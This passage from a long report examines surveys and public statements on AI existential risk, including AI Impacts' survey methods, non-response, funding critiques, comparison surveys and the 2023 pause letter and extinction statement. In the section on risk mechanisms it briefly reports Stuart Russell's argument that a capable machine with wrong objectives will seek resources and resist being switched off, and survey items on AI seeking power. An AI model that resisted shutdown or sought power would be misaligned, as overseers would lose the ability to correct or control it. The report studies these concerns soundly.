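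The risk figure is a median of round numbers, but the HLMI date comes from an average of curves. Each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averages all the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. It treats an answer of "never" as a date 100 million years away, whereas Müller and Bostrom had left such answers out. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls. The average also responds to changes anywhere in the sample, as any mean does. Still, the method did not create the shift in dates. Among people who named years directly, the typical wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 12 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of roughly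 8 to 17 years.

The simplest explanation is that most of the questions are not about timing. The outcomes question is conditional on HLMI and covers the long run, and the general and control versions have no deadline. A researcher can move her HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 without changing any of these answers, unless she thinks the speed of arrival affects the danger. Only the century version has a time limit, and there are no 2022 answers to compare it with. A commenter under AI Impacts' announcement of the results went further and argued that the HLMI date is a poor guide to extinction risk, because AI could kill everyone before anybody had observed HLMI.

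Opposing changes may also have canceled out. A researcher might have been alarmed by how fast AI was improving but reassured by how manageable the new chatbots seemed, or by the attention governments had begun to pay. The summary figures do not show whether this happened, because they do not include people's reasons for changing their minds. They do allow a rough comparison of timing and risk. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and their median on the extinction questions was 10%, against 5% for people from Europe and North America. But on the outcomes question, the Asian group's median was 5%, the same as the others'. AI Impacts has released the anonymized answers and announced an open codebase for them in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so readers can check whether individuals who gave early dates also gave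 high risks.

Other answers had changed by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and changed little over the next year. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023.

### Skipped questions

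In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace wrote that the software had shown each version of the extinction question to only a fraction of the 2022 survey's 738 respondents. Some readers had seen only 149 or 162 answers to a version and concluded that most people had refused to answer it. In 2023, people answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, and even the most-skipped question, about the automation of AI research, got answers from 90%.

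Unconcerned researchers may also leave when they see where the survey is heading. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. Grace worked out the worst case, in which the least worried 5% left early and another 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

This settles the matter for 2023 but not for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. If all 179 people who gave no answer to the outcomes question that year would have said less than 5%, the true median would be at the 34th percentile of the recorded answers, which is above zero but could well be 1% or 2%. The 2022 median looks sound today mainly because the 2023 survey reproduced it with hardly anyone dropping out. AI Impacts lists ten places that cited the 2022 survey, including five articles or podcasts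 from *The New York Times*, and most of them appeared in 2023, before the larger survey was available.

### Who chooses to answer

Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably keener than others to take part in the survey. A few wrote in to make sure their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers made up roughly a tenth of respondents at most.

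A better check is to look only at respondents who had given the subject "a little" thought or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These people had little reason to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to spread alarm, so the 5% figure does not depend on activists. But the result also makes the figure less impressive as a forecast, because an answer of 5% from someone who cannot remember ever considering the question is not much of an estimate.

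Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject had a median of 9%. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of this group gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% is not safe to quote, because the same paper puts the group's median on that question at 5%, which is impossible if 71% of its members answered above 10%. The figure would also mean that almost none of the remaining 970 or so respondents, who had thought about the matter a moderate amount, answered 10% or more.

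The team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents using public information. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations and people in Asia also answered less often than average. Most of these gaps have little effect on the risk figures. Industry and academic researchers have the same 5% median, and if more people in Asia had answered, the extinction figures would probably have been a little higher. Seniority matters slightly more than the team suggests. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with twenty or more years in their field, whose median was therefore below 5%.

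If 48% of non-respondents would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of respondents, the median for everyone invited would be under 5%. No check that AI Impacts has run can rule out a difference that small. The median would probably fall only to 3% or 4%, though. For it to reach zero, more than half of the non-respondents would have to answer zero, over twice the share among respondents in 2022.

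Some people do stay away because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons, and only twelve gave them. Two of the twelve wanted to prevent such research from leading to advocacy for slowing AI progress or to attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation simply because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email to ask her for more work. She suspected that busy senior people would be underrepresented for the same reason, and the citation figures support her suspicion.

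Mitchell also objected that the six venues leave out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. The objection is fair, because the survey covers people who publish technical AI research, and researchers who study the social effects of AI might well answer differently.

### Affiliations and funders

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the published research, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. These donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. Critics suspect that these ties influenced the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism's campaigns, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on extinction at the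 expense of other issues.

Grace has replied that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. She says in AI Impacts' FAQ that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing one bias only to introduce another. She also told the magazine that she had written at length about the counterarguments to AI extinction.

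This is a convincing defense against the charge of manipulating the results. It does not address the milder complaint that donors who worry about extinction will fund people who think extinction is worth asking about. Such funding affects which questions get asked and how often the answers appear in the news. It doesn't make the answers false, and the wording and data are public, so anyone can check for slanted phrasing.

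The names on the invitation might also attract sympathetic respondents. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its alarm about AI. Before reminders, response rates were 8 or 9% for every logo and showed no sensible pattern across affiliations. But she was changing other parts of the email at the same time, and similar response rates do not prove that similar people responded. The 2016 round is more reassuring, because hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was already 5%.

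### What "extinction" covers, and how it would happen

In January 2024 headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This misquoted the survey, whose question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent could answer 5% while believing that nobody would die. Grace accepts almost all of this criticism. She chose the broader wording to include every outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, but she agrees that the survey cannot separate extinction from disempowerment. She also thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than extinction.

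Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" and draws attention away from more urgent problems. Dietterich objected that several questions make respondents assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and that hardly any respondents did a careful risk analysis.

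Dietterich is right about the outcomes question, but the three extinction questions do not contain that assumption, and they had higher means. Van Erven is partly right, because the general version names no mechanism. The control version briefly names one, loss of control, and people who saw it gave higher probabilities, so more detail would not necessarily have lowered the estimates.

AI Impacts also showed some respondents Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine with slightly wrong objectives will seek resources and resist being switched off, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other AI problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. Respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems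 in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median estimate was below 50%. Many researchers therefore take the standard argument seriously but doubt that AI systems will seek power, or at least that they will do so within twenty years.

The survey also asked about present-day harms. When 1,345 people rated eleven scenarios, 86% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A catastrophe from a powerful system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who considered it an extreme concern. Fifty-five percent of respondents thought people's worries about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic,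 slightly more chose faster (38%) than slower (35%). These answers make it hard to describe the profession as frightened, though they got much less attention than the 5% figure.

Grace replied to van Erven and Dietterich that the public should know whether AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility, and that at least one survey should ask them. The survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried, contrary to a common assumption, even if its exact figures are unreliable. It does not show that 5% is a good estimate of the danger. Dietterich's objection still holds on that point, because respondents did not have to give reasons for their numbers.

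### Contradictory forecasts

In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for machines doing every occupation. The gap was more than sixty years in each of the three rounds, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, headed a discussion of the results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Before answering the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, which may have made them more cautious. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt scientific work.

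If wording can shift a date by 69 years, it might also shift a probability a long way. In one experiment with members of the public, a change of wording cut estimates of AI extinction risk by several orders of magnitude. Grace doubts that researchers who answer 5% mean one in a million, because someone who thought the risk was that small and felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, which would be odd if those who answered 5% actually thought the risk was minuscule. This is a good reply to the suggestion that people mistyped their beliefs, but a weaker one to the possibility that many of them had no settled belief and would have given a different number after seeing a few examples of rare events. AI Impacts could easily test that by showing such examples to a random half of its next sample.

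The team says that its experts have no special skill at forecasting, and that such varied answers cannot all be close to the truth. Averaging many poor guesses sometimes gives a fairly accurate estimate, but this works best when the errors point in different directions. A misconception about AI shared by most of the 2,778 researchers would remain in the average.

### Publication and the fourth round

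The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had also published the 2016 results, published the paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds in October 2025, almost two years after the preprint. Publication resolves the complaint that the work could not get into a journal, but peer review cannot make up for the missing replies.

The 2024 results are overdue. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked for newer figures, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that they should be out soon. Her FAQ said the same in October and still listed them as "coming soon" in mid-June 2026. The results would provide the first repeat of the century version and the first check on whether the fall in the mean between 2022 and 2023 continued.

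## Researcher surveys that asked other people or other questions

In all three published rounds of AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome a 5% chance. AI Impacts ran every round with nearly the same wording and similar respondents, so the agreement between rounds can't show how much the result depends on who asks, how they ask, or who answers. Six other surveys give some idea.

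| Group | Answers | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | about 300 | under 20% | Chance that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad" | Median 2% |
| Language-processing researchers, 2022 | 327 | about 5% | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agree |
| Authors of AI preprints, 2024 | 3,718 | 5% finished the survey | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% existential risk |
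| AI experts, mostly academics, published 2025 | 111 | about 10% | Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | 43% agree |
| Leaders in AI safety, February 2026 | 59 | – | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk, March 2026 | 89 | about half the audience | Chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI if companies proceed unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% band |

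### The same outcomes, a lower median

Baobao Zhang and colleagues came closest to repeating AI Impacts' 2016 survey. In September and October 2019, they surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, the same two conferences AI Impacts had used, for *Forecasting AI Progress*. They asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist and to divide 100% probability among the same five long-run outcomes. Fewer than one in five invitees replied, and about 300 gave usable answers to this question. Their median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%.

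The 2019 survey's median of 2% is less than half the 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, but the underlying disagreement may be slight. Because answers cluster on round numbers, the medians could differ by this much if 52% of one sample and 48% of the other had answered 5% or more. The two samples hardly differed on timing, with a 50% date for human-level AI of 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2019 one. The most senior respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey also had a median below 5%. A typical machine-learning author therefore gives an answer between 2% and 5%, and the difference between those figures doesn't support strong conclusions.

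### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their main results cover 327 people who had published at least twice in the field's leading venues over the previous three years, roughly 5% of those who qualified. Of these, 36% agreed, either fully or weakly, that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues did not ask for a probability.

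*Survey*, a news digest from Improve the News, says in its headline that 36% of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe from AI. But those researchers agreed that such a catastrophe was plausible, and people can call something plausible without fearing it much. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% might agree with the statement, while a colleague who puts it at 10% might disagree because they take "plausible" to mean a higher chance. The digest also reports that nearly three-quarters of the researchers thought AI could soon bring revolutionary change to society, so many who rejected the catastrophe statement still expected AI to matter a great deal.

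The nearest comparison in AI Impacts' data is the 41% of researchers in 2023 who gave extinction or disempowerment within 100 years a chance of at least 10%. If the language researchers took "plausible" to mean about 10%, they were somewhat less worried, because a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war need not be existential and should therefore be more likely. The comparison is inexact, though, because the item covers only harm from decisions that AI systems make, not people using AI as a weapon. Respondents also answered before the release of ChatGPT, and some objected to the mention of nuclear war and said they would have agreed with something milder. The result can't confirm or refute a median of 5%, but it does show that, in a survey unconnected to AI Impacts, about a third of a neighboring research community endorsed a very strong statement about the danger.

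### What researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer

Michael and colleagues, like AI Impacts, still raised the idea of catastrophe in their questions. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, complained to Scientific American that many of its questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of describing the risk.

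Their own survey, from University College London, went to 99,516 people in June and July 2024. The team picked them at random from people who had recently written AI preprints and offered no payment. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, 77% of them in universities or research organizations.

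One item was a free-text question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, ahead of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, below hype (5.1%).

The 3.4% figure slightly understates worry about losing control of AI, because some related answers were put in other categories. "Alignment and control", which covers whether AI systems will act in accordance with human values, made up 4.0% of answers, and "disempowerment" made up 1.0%. Together the three categories account for at most 8.4%, and less if some answers were counted in more than one. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, makes roughly this point in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledging that the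 headline figure "doesn't tell the full story".

The 8.4% figure is compatible with a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. If a thousand researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, regarded a flood of convincing fake videos as nearly certain, and named the most likely harm as their greatest worry, none would mention extinction, but their median probability would still be 5%. The open question allows only one worry, and people tend to pick something that is already happening or that they might do something about. AI Impacts found the same pattern in its own 2023 sample, where respondents were far more likely to express serious concern about deepfakes than to put a high probability on extinction.

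A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million deaths on average, far more than anyone expects from fake news. If researchers firmly believed the 5% figure and ranked their worries by expected harm, existential risk should have come near the top of their open answers, but it did not. Most people don't rank worries that way. Few would name nuclear war as their main concern, though many would give it a chance worth worrying about. The researchers' belief could still be sincere, but most of those who hold it don't seem to think about it much.

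O'Donovan and colleagues go further, concluding that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The rest of their data only partly supports this. Only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%). The complaint that asking for probabilities hides disagreement has even less support, since AI Impacts' respondents gave answers from 0% to 100%. An open-ended question shows what comes to mind, but not how likely respondents think it is.

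### Do the unworried know the arguments?

If most researchers rarely think about existential risk, those who dismiss it may never have heard the arguments for it. Field (2025) set out to test this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors but also about 100 doctoral students and some personal contacts, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. About ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the study.

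Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. Most (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Those percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that a danger deserves professional attention and that newspapers exaggerate it. But a writer could easily use the same survey to report that experts are worried or that they are not.

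Safety researchers and academics differed widely, which the overall percentages don't show. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.3 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and safety researchers averaged 1.6. For "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3.

Field also tested familiarity with AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that very different agents share some intermediate goals. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it, which the paper's own figures contradict.) Respondents who knew more about the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Of those familiar with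 scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" claim is 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work.

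Field also ran a better test, which was to give people the arguments and see whether they changed their minds. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Those who read the warnings became at most slightly more concerned, and the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it makes it unlikely that a few pages of argument would convert most sceptics.

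### People who gather to talk about the risk

At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens extinction, then answered a moderator's counterarguments and the audience's questions for most of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

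The hour-long talk apparently changed people's estimates more than a few pages of reading did, but these people had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The study had no comparison group, the audience knew which answer the speaker hoped for, and Soares is one of its two authors. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Anyone who expected governments to step in would give a higher answer under that assumption than to AI Impacts' original question. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as people who did not, which is some evidence against the theory that ignorance keeps estimates low.

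In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security polled its attendees, who lead organizations or do influential work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's future. They were an expert but unrepresentative group. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among researchers in AI Impacts' survey. The question covered disasters from any cause. Some respondents attributed most of their figure to disempowerment, and one put the chance of extinction below 10%.

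Hardly anyone becomes a leader in AI safety after concluding that AI is safe, and one critic of the poll complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas. It is reasonable to ask specialists about a danger, as one would ask seismologists about earthquakes. Unlike in AI safety, though, a seismologist who thinks a region is safe is still a seismologist, and earthquakes eventually show which seismologists were right. The 25% figure is good evidence of what this community believes, but weak evidence that researchers in general would reach the same number if they studied the subject for longer, because nobody knows how many people looked into it, found the case unconvincing and went to work on something else.

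Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than researchers' estimates do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models AI Impacts' general question in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers. The models' answers probably reflect human writing on the subject, including published expert surveys.

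### Support for slowing down

Some surveys asked researchers about the pace of AI development, which is a separate question from the odds they give. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them more optimistic. In Field's survey, 42% thought people should build artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon", and another 7% said never. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

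The three figures suggest growing caution, but they do not establish a trend, because the samples and the options differed. They also do not imply that estimates of extinction risk have risen, since a researcher could want a slowdown because of job losses, cyberattacks or the concentration of power in a few companies. Researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT surveyed 272 AI experts for a study published in June 2026, and the main findings concerned dangers of this kind. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that the study found AI to be a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector.

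## The two statements of 2023

In the spring of 2023, hundreds of researchers, along with executives of companies building AI, signed two public warnings about the technology. Unlike answers to surveys, which are private, the warnings carried the signers' names. The Future of Life Institute published the first in March, calling for a six-month pause. The Center for AI Safety published the second, a single sentence about the risk of extinction, in May.

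### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute's 2015 letter had not asked anyone to stop any work.

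"Pause Giant AI Experiments" makes much of its case through four questions: whether humanity should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and "risk loss of control of our civilization." Only the last two concern existential risk, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's remark that it might at some point be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and said that point had come.

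Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first heard of the letter when asked to sign it. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the amount of computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. The letter doesn't set a threshold, though the approach seems workable.

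More than 1,100 people signed within days. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company had helped create a popular image generator (Fortune, 2023), as well as Bengio and Russell. In May, the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose noted that few signers came from the leading AI laboratories. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures, but *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives a figure of over 50,000 after less than two months. Perhaps the larger number included unverified names.

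False signatures were a problem from the start. The institute dates the letter 22 March and had circulated it under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media before the planned release, and other people maliciously added names to the list. The false signatures included those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began to verify new signatures and said the names at the top of the list were genuine, but this assurance doesn't cover the thousands of names further down. A few hundred false names would hardly change a total of 30,000, but a false signature from someone as well known as LeCun matters much more because readers judge such a letter by its famous signers.

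### What the companies did in the six months

No pause followed. Mollman reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (2023) that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one. In September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) listed the investment among many signs that AI development was accelerating and concluded that the pause "was more like a firing gun".

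In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with parts of the letter but said that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to Business Insider, he also said that an earlier draft had wrongly described OpenAI as already training GPT-5. In May he told the US Senate that the company had no plans to start training it within the next six months (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023). If OpenAI kept to that plan, it did not train GPT-5 in the period the signatories had named, though it never agreed to a pause. The signatories had asked every laboratory for a public commitment that outsiders could verify, so this fell well short of what they wanted. Google was meanwhile building Gemini, which it intended to be its most powerful system yet.

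By September the letter's organizer, Anthony Aguirre, was talking about slowing AI down through a British government summit on AI safety. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called this a subtle reframing of the original goal. One signer, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter had given companies a way to justify being cautious and that they probably had slowed down, but said it was impossible to know whether they had.

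### Why people signed it

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed while the letter was still in the news. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories.

Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. Most of them also did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes raised in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

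They signed to draw attention to the issue, some hoping to alert regulators and others to correct what the public believed about AI. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. When the students asked what worried them, the signers talked about misinformation, fraud, job losses, weapons and the concentration of power far more than about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher and signer who did worry mainly about extinction, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

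This course paper had a small sample, and signers with unusual reasons may have been keener than others to explain themselves, so it can't show how common each motive was among the 30,000 signers. But a few cases are enough to show that signing a long letter does not imply agreement with its contents, and the institute had approached most of these respondents in person. Journalists who counted the signers as people who feared for humanity's survival were therefore guessing, and they were wrong about many of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents.

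### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, deliberately kept the statement short. He told Roose that a list of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message. He also wanted signatures from experts who disagreed about which dangers were most serious and what to do about them. He similarly told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details", as Meyer recounts in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Altman, who had raised this kind of objection to the pause letter, signed the shorter statement.

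The center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. Employees at the big laboratories then began to sign it. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and so avoided the false names that had appeared on the pause letter.

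More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by its release on 30 May. They included Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did Bill Gates, several professors at Chinese universities, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

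No leader from Meta signed, and neither did LeCun, who ran its AI research and had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Musk and Wozniak, the most famous signers of the pause letter, did not sign either. These absences don't prove refusal, since some people may not have received the text or had time for it. LeCun very probably disagreed, as he had argued against such fears for years. But Musk had been calling AI the biggest threat to human existence since 2014, so his absence is weak evidence of what he believed.

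### What a signature shows

Anyone who sincerely signed the May statement thought that extinction from AI was possible and that reducing the risk should be a high global priority. A signature does not show how likely the signer thought extinction was, when it might come, or what anyone should do about it.

People with very different estimates of the risk could sign, as with Asilomar principle 21. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, a toll that would rank among the worst disasters in history, so someone with that estimate could sign as sincerely as someone who puts the chance at one in two. The estimates that signers have published vary widely.

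The center's own press release went further than the signed sentence, with a headline that described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had only put the two dangers on the same list of priorities. A signer could easily have believed that nuclear war was ten times more likely, or that extinction from AI was unlikely but badly neglected.

Signatures, unlike survey answers, also can't be used to calculate what share of people agreed, because nobody knows how many saw the May statement and decided not to sign. Even if all 350 initial signers had been among the 18,459 researchers AI Impacts could contact for its 2023 survey, they would have made up about 2% of that group. This is not evidence that the other 98% disagreed, but it means the list cannot show what most AI researchers thought.

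A signature on the short statement is better evidence of what the signer believes than a signature on the long letter. Vardi could reject almost every line of the pause letter and still sign it because he supported its general direction. The short statement is a single sentence, so someone who rejects it has no other part to endorse. A person could still sign it insincerely or to please a colleague.

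The center also wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that people know others share their concern. A researcher who worries about extinction but thinks few colleagues do may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. That fear has much less basis once Hinton and three chief executives have signed. Hendrycks told Roose that many people had voiced such worries in private, and called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can respectably discuss.

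If Hendrycks was right, part of the apparent change in expert opinion in 2023 was a change in what experts were willing to say publicly. The median in AI Impacts' surveys was the same before and after the two statements, which fits this explanation fairly well.

### Objections

The best-known complaint about the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cites. The first source in its first footnote, on the risks of AI, is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds made machines seem responsible for what companies do and drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration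 of power. They wanted rules that would force companies to document their training data and answer for what their products generate, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

Bender made the same objection to the May statement, writing that people should worry about the real harms done in the name of AI and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

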